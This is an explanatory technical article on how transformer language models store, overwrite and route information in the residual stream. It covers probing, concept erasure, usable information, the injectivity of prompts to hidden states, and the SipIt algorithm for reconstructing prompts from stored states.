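# How transformer language models keep, overwrite and route information in the residual stream

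## The residual stream and how layers read and write it

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts what comes next. It first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and the much larger GPT-3 has 96. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. Researchers call the vector at each token position the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is called a state.

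The residual stream vector at each position has the same length at every layer. In GPT-2 Small, it is 768 numbers. Those numbers have to hold what the model has worked out about the token and its context, take in new results from every layer, and end up as a prediction of the next token, which may have little to do with the original token. If a text breaks off after "Barack", for example, the vector at that position begins as a representation of "Barack" and must end up giving "Obama" a high score. Anything else the layers need along the way, such as the fact that this is a person's name, has to fit into the same 768 numbers. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to work out from it what the model kept, what it lost and which layer was responsible.

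### From token to prediction

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix stores one vector for each of them, and the model looks up the right one and adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The total is the first state. (Many later models put no position vector into the stream and bring position in only when attention heads compare tokens.)

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head does two separate jobs.

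One job is deciding where to look. The head computes a query vector from the state at the current position and a key vector from the state at every position up to and including the current one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The other job is deciding what to copy. A fixed matrix M, which the model learned in training, turns the state at each position into the vector that the head will carry over from there. If αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is the state at j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

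write = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ M xⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ change with the text, but M is the same for every text. In GPT-2 Small, each head compresses what it copies to 64 numbers, so its writes can vary only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream.

Attention heads can read the states at earlier positions, so the vector at the last position need not hold the whole prompt. A head in a later layer can retrieve a detail from the start of the text if that detail is still readable in the state at its original position.

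The MLP is a large set of neurons that works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed response. A neuron has a reading direction r and a writing direction w, both vectors with the same dimension as the stream. It takes the dot product of r with the state x, passes the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds g(r·x) w to the stream. The MLP's total write is the sum of its neurons' contributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform features and recall facts.

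Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. The usual procedure, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, which one can fold into the weights of the layer reading the copy. This is why most papers leave normalisation out of their equations. But the divisor depends on the whole state, so as the stream grows, an old write of unchanged length reaches later layers at a smaller scale.

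After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

### Adding without overwriting

Put together, one layer does this to the state h at each position:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here aₗ is the attention write, which the heads compute from the states after layer l − 1, and mₗ is the MLP write, which the neurons compute from hₗ₋₁ + aₗ. (A few models run the two side by side.) Applying the rule layer after layer, starting from the embedding h₀, gives the final state of GPT-2 Small as a plain sum:

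h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

Each attention write is the sum of 12 head writes. Apart from constant bias terms, the final state is therefore exactly the sum of the embedding, 144 head writes and 12 MLP writes, 157 vectors in all. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses the same decomposition to describe exactly what any layer receives as input.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the residual stream with classical feed-forward networks, in which each layer replaces the previous representation. A transformer can add to the value already in the stream, but no step assigns a new value to the stream or any part of it.

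Layers only add to the stream, so a model can remove something only by cancelling it. Suppose a head in layer 3 writes 2u, where u is some direction in the stream. To clear it, a component in layer 9 has to read how much of u is present and write −2u. If it writes −1.5u, 0.5u remains. Elhage and colleagues write that information "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it", and they saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information this way.

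Persistence in this sense doesn't guarantee that a later layer can recover what was written. If layer 3 writes 2u and an unrelated component writes 3u, the stream holds 5u, and a layer that reads along u gets 5. Layer 3's write is still a term in the sum, but that reading alone doesn't show that layer 3 contributed 2.

The terms of the sum also depend on one another. The heads in layer 9 compute their writes from a state that already contains everything layers 1 to 8 added, so changing one early write can change many later ones. This is a large part of why a complete list of the 157 vectors is not enough to determine which component mattered.

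### Virtual weights

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) credit this view of the transformer to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist and say that Elhage and colleagues made it popular. The additive design goes back to two earlier kinds of neural network, highway networks and LSTMs. Elhage and colleagues contributed the idea of the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and is the only way the layers communicate. They worked this out on models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the argument about the stream also applies to full-sized models. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states it as a formal proposition for standard transformers of any depth.

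The residual stream directly connects any two layers, however far apart they are. Suppose component A in layer 2 writes to the stream through a matrix W, and component B in layer 9 reads from it through a matrix R. Both steps are linear, so the part of B's input that comes directly from A is RW times whatever A computed, up to the normalising factor. The product RW is the virtual weight between A and B. The model behaves as if it had such a matrix for every pair of an earlier and a later component, although it doesn't store any of them.

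The virtual weight between two neurons is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's writing direction and the later neuron's reading direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the virtual weight is zero and the later neuron receives nothing directly from the earlier one. Attention heads read the stream to compute queries, keys and values, so an earlier component can affect which positions a later head attends to as well as what it copies from them. A virtual weight covers only the direct connection between two components, so it leaves out anything that a layer in between derives from the earlier component's output and passes on.

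For years researchers used virtual weights by hand, on a few heads at a time. Wang computed a normalised version for every eligible pair in seven models, including about 620 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 Small. The score for two neurons is the absolute cosine between the direction the earlier one writes to and the direction the later one reads from. Wang found 140,927 pairs that score 0.2 or more, a tiny share of the total but about ten thousand times the 14 or so expected if the directions were random. Strong departures from chance are much more common among heads. Averaged over the three ways of reading, 70% to 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, score more than two standard deviations from the chance level. Many of these score below it, meaning that the later head reads from directions that the earlier one hardly writes to.

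These figures come from the weights alone, so they show which connections exist but not what passes along them on a given text. Wang also checked the most strongly connected neurons, those with a score of at least 0.5, on natural text. Their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so at least some of these connections seem to be in use.

### A channel with limited bandwidth

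Components communicate by writing to the residual stream along some directions and reading from it along others, so giving each message its own dimensions would keep messages from interfering. Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads are narrow enough to write to completely separate parts of the stream and never interact. They also found that in wide models the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other uses.

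The residual stream, however, has far too few dimensions for every attention head and MLP neuron to have its own space. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists GPT-2 Small with a stream 768 wide, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. The heads in one layer write from 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, so they would fill the stream if each head had its own space. Over 12 layers, the heads have 12 × 768 = 9,216 writing dimensions. Each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 3,072, which adds 36,864 over 12 layers. The total is 46,080 writing dimensions for a stream of 768, or 60 to 1.

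The ratio grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, counting only neurons, there are 100 times as many neurons before that layer as the stream has dimensions, and 100 times as many after it. They therefore call the stream a bottleneck and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret.

The count gives the number of separate sources that could write to the residual stream, not how much they actually write. On any one token, many of them may write little or nothing, or several may write much the same thing. The count does rule out reserving separate dimensions for every source, so a model of this shape has to share dimensions. It can do this by clearing old material to make room or by superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

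If you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads or writes it to match, the model would behave exactly as before (given the usual treatment of normalisation). The 768 individual coordinates therefore have no special status in this picture, so researchers look for features as directions, which may involve all 768 coordinates.

### How researchers examine the stream

Five tools account for most of the evidence about what the stream holds and what the model does with it.

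A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a state. High accuracy on new examples shows that the state contains this information in a form the probe can extract. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use the information, since a state can hold information left over from earlier processing.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, multiplies an intermediate state by the unembedding matrix as if that state were the final one. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. The lens can miss information because middle layers may hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up.

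Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to one component's write instead of the whole residual state. Because the final state is a sum of such writes and the unembedding is linear, each component gets a score for a given token, and these scores add up to the token's logit if the final normalising factor is held fixed. A component's score does not include how later layers responded to its write.

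Ablation means removing or replacing what a component writes to the residual stream and measuring how much the model's output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that using zeros can push the model into states unlike any it normally produces, and the result may then be weak evidence of the component's usual role.

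Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on a different prompt, then recomputes the rest of the forward pass. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching what an MLP writes to the residual stream changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Such a change shows that the patched value can affect the answer, either directly or through later layers that respond to it.

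## Five senses in which information can be kept or lost

Researchers often write that a state "contains" some information or that a layer has "lost" it. Depending on the tool they used, they can mean quite different things by this. There are at least five separate claims:

1. Exact recovery: with unlimited computing power and perfect precision, one could work out the information from the state.
2. Robust recovery: one could still do so after noise or rounding had slightly changed the state.
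3. Decodability: a reader of some stated, limited kind, usually a linear probe, can predict the information from the state.
4. Use: later layers respond to the information, so changing it changes what the model does.
5. Persistence: the vector that a component originally wrote is still in the stream, in its original direction.

If a property is decodable, or if later layers use it, then the state must hold at least some information about it. Otherwise, information can be kept in one sense and lost in another. Suppose a layer finds 2u in the stream and writes −2u + 2v. The projection ratio, which measures how much of the original write remains along u, drops to zero, so the write no longer persists. But any later layer can still read the 2 along v. A write can also persist without being recoverable, as when two components write along the same direction.

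### Why deeper states can be easier to read

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what a computation can do. If X is some data, Y is a property one wants to know and f is any fixed computation, then

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Each transformer layer is a fixed computation on the states from the layer before, so the states after layer 9, taken together, cannot hold more information about Y than those after layer 8. No layer's states can hold more information about Y than the prompt does.

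Yet probes often become more accurate with depth. This can happen without any gain in information, as a small example shows. Suppose a state holds two random bits, a and b, along separate directions, and a probe must predict a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of a and b. The average state is (½, ½) whether the bits differ or match, so a logistic regression probe can do no better than predict 50% every time. Now suppose an MLP neuron computes n = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1, and writes n along a third direction. For all four inputs, a + b − 2n equals a XOR b, so a linear probe can now predict it perfectly. The state contains one bit of information about a XOR b both before and after n is added.

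Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that does change in such cases. One first chooses a family V of predictors that the reader may use. The usable information, or V-information, that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss a predictor in V can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. Usable information is the first minus the second. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is proportional to R², the share of variance the best regression explains, if V contains only linear regressions. In the XOR example, with logistic regression as V, usable information rises from 0 bits to 1.

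The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information, because computation can create it. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but any realistic reader can predict far more from the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information but a linear reader can use little of it.

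A linear probe only roughly approximates what the model's own layers can extract. Each neuron in an MLP layer first computes a linear function of its input, but the layer as a whole can use a XOR b even when a linear probe cannot detect it.

The inequality also does not apply to one position on its own. The state at position 20 after layer 9 depends on the states at positions 1 to 20 after layer 8, so attention can bring in information that position 20 lacked or restore information it had lost. The limit applies only to all those positions together.

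In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions together with a passage that either agreed or conflicted with what the model had memorised. They trained a linear probe on the state at the last position to tell the two cases apart. Its accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. They concluded that the stream "does not contain information about knowledge conflict at the early layers". The result supports only the narrower claim that a linear probe could not find this information at the last position in those layers. The passage was in the prompt and the model's memory is in its fixed weights, so the early states at all positions together determined whether the two conflicted. Accuracy may have risen because attention carried the evidence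 to the last position, because layers turned it into a linear form, or both.

### Signals too small to read

Information can be exactly recoverable without being robustly recoverable. Suppose a model stores a bit as either 0 or 0.001 along some direction. With perfect precision, a reader can recover the bit by checking whether the value is above 0.0005. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added, even the best possible reader guesses the bit correctly only 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

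A transformer normally has no internal random noise, but computers round the numbers they store. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 is about 0.008, so adding 0.001 to a coordinate that equals 1 leaves it unchanged.

A probe can also fail to read a small signal when there is no noise. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, shrank one part of a representation to 3% of its size. An ordinary least-squares probe still predicted that part with an R² of 0.954, the same as before. The R² of a ridge regression probe, which penalises large weights, fell to 0.139, because reading a small signal takes large weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves that shrinking coordinates without deleting them keeps every linear readout possible in principle, but notes that limited data and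 numerical problems can still hurt a fitted probe.

The size of a signal also affects how fast a new readout can learn to decode it. Li and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted new linear readouts to them. Once a variable's variance had dropped 200-fold, a new readout took as long to learn it as one fitted to an untrained network, although a probe without a weight penalty could still decode the variable with an R² of 0.93.

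### What a probe shows

A successful probe shows decodability, and there are two common reasons not to conclude more.

One is that the probe itself may do the computing. In the XOR example, a probe with a hidden layer can learn to compute a XOR b from the two bits before the model has computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much probes can learn by themselves. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

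| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was hardly better at the real task but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy at memorising, and they recommend probes with high selectivity. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

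Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this reasoning. They argue that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, there is no difference between learning a task and decoding it. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also show that if different sentences always produce different states, which later work proved for many transformers under certain conditions, then the states of all the words together hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. An unlimited probe would then give the same result for every layer. They conclude that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

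I think both sides are right about different claims. Pimentel and colleagues are right about exact recovery. Comparisons between layers are about decodability, and they mean little unless one states how powerful the probe is. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be.

The other reason for caution, which Barez and colleagues stress, is that later layers may never use what a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. They removed a property from BERT's last layer by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions those probes relied on, then checked how well BERT still predicted words. Deleting part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random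 directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could also identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on a property.

Li and colleagues found the same gap in a setting where they knew exactly what information the model needed. They trained small transformers on sequences that depended on two hidden variables, then fine-tuned them on a task that required only one. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe was 98% as good as before at decoding the part of the unneeded variable that helps predict the next token. To measure how much the model still used that variable, they swapped in histories that differed only in it. The model's decisions responded 15% as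 strongly as before. In larger models, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on one task, a probe of the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into smaller features and found that those closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones driving the model's answers. Features chosen for both closeness and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen for closeness alone.

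A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the information may be stored in a nonlinear form, be too small for that probe to detect, or be at another position.

### When an erased property comes back

Deleting directions one probe at a time is crude, and Elazar and colleagues had to delete hundreds of them for some properties. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise method, least-squares concept erasure, also called LEACE. It rests on a theorem that, under the usual convex measures of error, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the property. Equivalently, the property has zero covariance with every coordinate of the state. LEACE makes the smallest linear edit that brings these covariances to zero. For a property that is a single number, the edit removes one direction.

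The guarantee covers only linear readers. In the XOR example, the average state is already the same for both answers, so LEACE would change nothing, even though the two bits fully determine the answer.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can survive such an edit. The experiment used AION-1, a transformer that takes in images and brightness measurements of galaxies. AION-1 is not a language model, but the version they used has the same width and number of layers as GPT-2 Small. They erased spatial extent, meaning how spread out a galaxy's light is. To do this, they fitted LEACE to the average of the states over all tokens after layer 1 and applied the edit to every token.

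| Where the probe reads | R² without erasure | R² with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After layer 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

A single attention step made spatial extent almost fully decodable again. Everything after the edit is computed from the edited states, so by the data processing inequality those states together must still have held the information. After the edit, the information no longer persisted along the erased direction and could no longer be linearly decoded from the average, but it could still be recovered.

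The guarantee applied only to that average, which may help explain the result. Suppose one token holds +s and another holds −s. Their average is zero whatever s is, but an attention head that weights them 0.7 and 0.3 computes 0.4s. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether something like this happened, the model recomputed the erased representation, or it formed a different one.

The erasure did have a lasting effect on how well redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to estimate its distance, could be decoded from AION-1's states. At the end of the encoder, the R² of a redshift probe fell from 0.918 to 0.865, but only to 0.908 when the researchers fitted the eraser to shuffled labels. The information that came back therefore did not fully replace what they had erased. A separate test showed that the model uses spatial extent. Replacing each galaxy's image with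 a compact blob of the same brightness cut the R² of the model's redshift predictions from 0.931 to 0.556. Yet switching off the attention head in layer 1 from which spatial extent was easiest to decode lowered that R² by less than 0.001.

Language models sometimes show the same kind of recovery. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. Removing it from later layers left gaps of 17 to 46 points. But when they hid the word itself, so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing the information at layer 2 left probes on later layers at 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% expected from always guessing the most common part of speech.

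*LEACE* applies the edit at every layer in turn to keep a property from coming back, fitting each edit to states that the earlier edits have already changed. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information in linear form, which a probe's accuracy could not have shown.

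## Can two different prompts reach the same state?

A transformer computes its prediction from the final state at the last position. If two different prompts produced exactly the same state there, the model would make the same prediction for both, and no probe could identify from that state which prompt had produced it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, a randomly initialised and then trained transformer gives every prompt a different final state with probability one. The map from prompts to final states is then injective, even though several of the transformer's operations are many-to-one. LayerNorm turns a vector and its double into almost the same output. Attention replaces many vectors with one weighted average, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. GELU, the nonlinear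 function in GPT-2's neurons, gives the same output for many pairs of negative inputs.

### Why collisions are exceptional

The two facts are consistent because a model's prompts are sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and there are only finitely many such sequences for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length.

For example, let f(x) = (x − θ)², where θ is an adjustable parameter. If x can be any real number, f is two-to-one whatever θ is. But when the inputs are limited to the whole numbers from 1 to 10, two different inputs i and j give the same output only if θ = (i + j)/2. This happens for just 17 values of θ, from 1.5 to 9.5, so a θ drawn at random from a continuous range gives all ten inputs different outputs with probability one.

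The proof extends this idea to a full transformer. Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and r(s; θ) is the final state at the last position of prompt s. For a fixed prompt, r is a real-analytic function of θ, which means that it equals a convergent power series near any value of θ. r is real-analytic because each operation in the model is, and so is any combination of such operations.

Now take two prompts, s and t, and measure the gap between their states:

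h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²

The two prompts reach the same state at every θ where h is zero. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area.

A single θ that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can set all the layers' weights to zero. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus its position vector, and we can choose the embeddings and position vectors so that this sum differs between the prompts. If the prompts have the same length and last token but differ earlier, one attention head is enough. We can set its weights so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ, and the head copies something different in each case.

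For each pair of different prompts, the parameters that give both prompts the same state form a set with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has zero volume. If the initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one no two different prompts reach the same state at initialization.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training for any finite number of gradient descent steps does not make collisions likely. One step moves the parameters θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. To make collisions likely, a step would have to map a region that has volume to a set that has none. The determinant det(I − η∇²L) measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes around θ. It is a real-analytic function of θ and is not zero when all the parameters are zero, so it vanishes only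 on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible, so it cannot reduce a region with volume to a set with none.

### Which models the proof covers

The requirement that every operation be real-analytic excludes ReLU, an older nonlinear function with a sharp corner at zero. This matters little in practice because all 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama 3, Gemma and DeepSeek-V3, use smooth functions that qualify.

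A bigger problem is that the proof assumes learned position vectors added to the embeddings, as in GPT-2. Most recent models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. If such a model reads one token repeated n times, with nothing before it, all the states start out equal, so a head copies the same vector from every position. Rotary encoding can change the attention weights, but a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights are. The states therefore remain equal through every layer, and the last state is the same however many times the token is repeated. *Know Your Limits* (2025), a study of models that rebuild text from one repeated embedding, treats rotary encoding as making the embedding at each position unique, but conjectures that the differences may be too small for the model to use well. In standard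 rotary encoding, which doesn't rotate the copied vectors, the states would not differ at all.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, states the theorem in a form that allows for such cases: either some pair of prompts collides for every setting of the parameters, or collisions occur only on a set of measure zero. A rotary model that accepts a bare repeated token belongs to the first kind. Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 normally avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a special start token before the text. The number of repeats then changes how much weight that token gets. The proof probably extends to these models, but it would need new separating examples.

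The training argument covers plain gradient descent, on single examples or batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Von Strauss extends it to other smooth updates and argues that these include Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Neither proof covers low-precision training or gradient clipping, which caps large updates and is routine in training large models. On a computer, the parameters can take only finitely many values, so the "probability zero" result strictly holds only for an idealised model with real-valued parameters.

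Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states. Two states that differ by 10⁻³⁰ count as different. The theorem therefore establishes that a prompt can be recovered from its exact state, but only measurements can show whether recovery would still work with noise or rounding.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection called The Pile and Python code. They compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all, and counted a collision if every coordinate agreed to within roughly one part in 100,000. They found none in any model or layer. The closest pairs were this far apart:

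| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

States become longer as layers add to them, so the growth in separation with depth does not mean that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found similar growth in Llama 3 and Qwen models, but when he divided the separation by the average length of the states, it stayed roughly constant across layers.

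In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. They reported comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model and again finding no collisions. Gemma 3, with its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, would give that total if they compared only continuations of the same prompt, at about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten. (GPT-2 Small, the other model in this test, has a much smaller vocabulary and would give about 13 billion in total.) If so, the two prompts in each pair differed only in their last token. A model can keep such prompts apart more easily than prompts that end in the same way and differ only far back, because the last state starts out as the last token's embedding.

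### Recovering a prompt with SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from its states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position after some chosen layer. It works from left to right:

1. At the first position, try a token from the vocabulary, run the model up to the chosen layer and compare the resulting state with the observed one.
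2. If they match to within a small tolerance, accept the token. Otherwise, try another.
3. Move to the next position, put the accepted tokens in front, and repeat.

This works because a state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Once SipIt has recovered the earlier tokens, only the current token is unknown. The number of trials needed to recover a prompt of T tokens is therefore at most T times the vocabulary size.

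SipIt reduces the number of tokens it must test by replacing the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector. It uses the gradient to move this vector to bring the computed state closer to the observed one, then tests the untested token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts, in an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama, and tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

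These results matter for privacy because anyone with the model and a full set of stored states can recover the text. They are much weaker evidence that the last state holds the whole prompt. SipIt gets a separate state for each token, and each state started as that token's embedding. Before the first layer, one could recover the prompt by looking up each vector in the embedding matrix. With only the last state, an exhaustive search over 20-token prompts in GPT-2 would cover about 10⁹⁴ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

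*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) examines which tokens are hard to recover. Its method also uses the states at every position, but it finishes adjusting the vector before it tests any tokens. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, the method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when limited to testing the 2,000 nearest tokens. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a set used to compare the two methods, and was at least 27 times faster.

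Most failures in the 2,000-candidate runs involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Tokens that begin with a space made up 417 of the 542 failures. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common words are crowded together, so a small error can make the wrong token the nearest. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbors, and the method recovered these tokens much more reliably.

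The failure counts alone are weak support for this. Common words would top a list of failures even if every token were equally hard, and so would tokens that begin with a space, since most tokens in ordinary English text do. The 542 failures also came from only about 150 prompts, so some probably happened because an earlier mistake had given the method the wrong prefix. The correct token was usually near the top of the candidate list, so these were failures of the search, not collisions.

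### How much rounding a state can survive

Von Strauss measures how close a model is to a collision by its margin m, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a given set. No two states can collide if each moves by less than m/2, but the two closest will collide if each moves m/2 towards the other.

A second measure, the co-Lipschitz constant, takes into account how different the prompts are:

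α = min ‖r(s) − r(t)‖ / (number of positions where s and t differ)

The minimum is taken over all pairs of different prompts of equal length. A small α means changing many tokens can move the state very little. Von Strauss estimated it from random pairs, using the lowest 1% of ratios, and found that it fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. Part of this fall occurs because unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so doubling their length roughly halves the ratio even if their states stay equally far apart. The margin, relative to the length of the state vectors, was fairly stable.

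Rounding is one kind of disturbance. If the allowed values of each coordinate are δ apart, rounding moves a coordinate by at most δ/2 and a state with d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. Two different states therefore cannot collide if δ < m/√d, which is m/64 for a width of 4,096. Coarser rounding does not necessarily cause collisions.

Von Strauss tested this by computing the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at normal precision and then rounding them. Rounding to 8 bits per coordinate produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues tested 4-bit models and found no collisions. The smallest distance between final states was 1.5 to 5 times larger in their 4-bit and 8-bit models than in the full-precision ones.

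Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the model's weights, while von Strauss rounded the states themselves. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, but it still computes its states at a higher precision, so they can take a vast number of values. Rounding the states left each coordinate with about 16 possible values, and the spacing between them depended on the largest coordinate in the whole layer. If that coordinate is 30, the 4-bit values are 4 apart, and every number between −2 and 2 becomes 0. States that differ only in coordinates within that range then become identical. Von Strauss acknowledges that a better choice of spacing might avoid many of these collisions. Von Strauss also never fed the rounded states back into the model, so the experiment shows what a 4-bit copy of a state loses, but not how a model running on 4-bit states would behave.

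### More prompts than states

On real hardware, some different prompts must reach the same state. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, and 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than there are states, so at least two of them must share a state, and the model accepts prompts more than 30 times that long.

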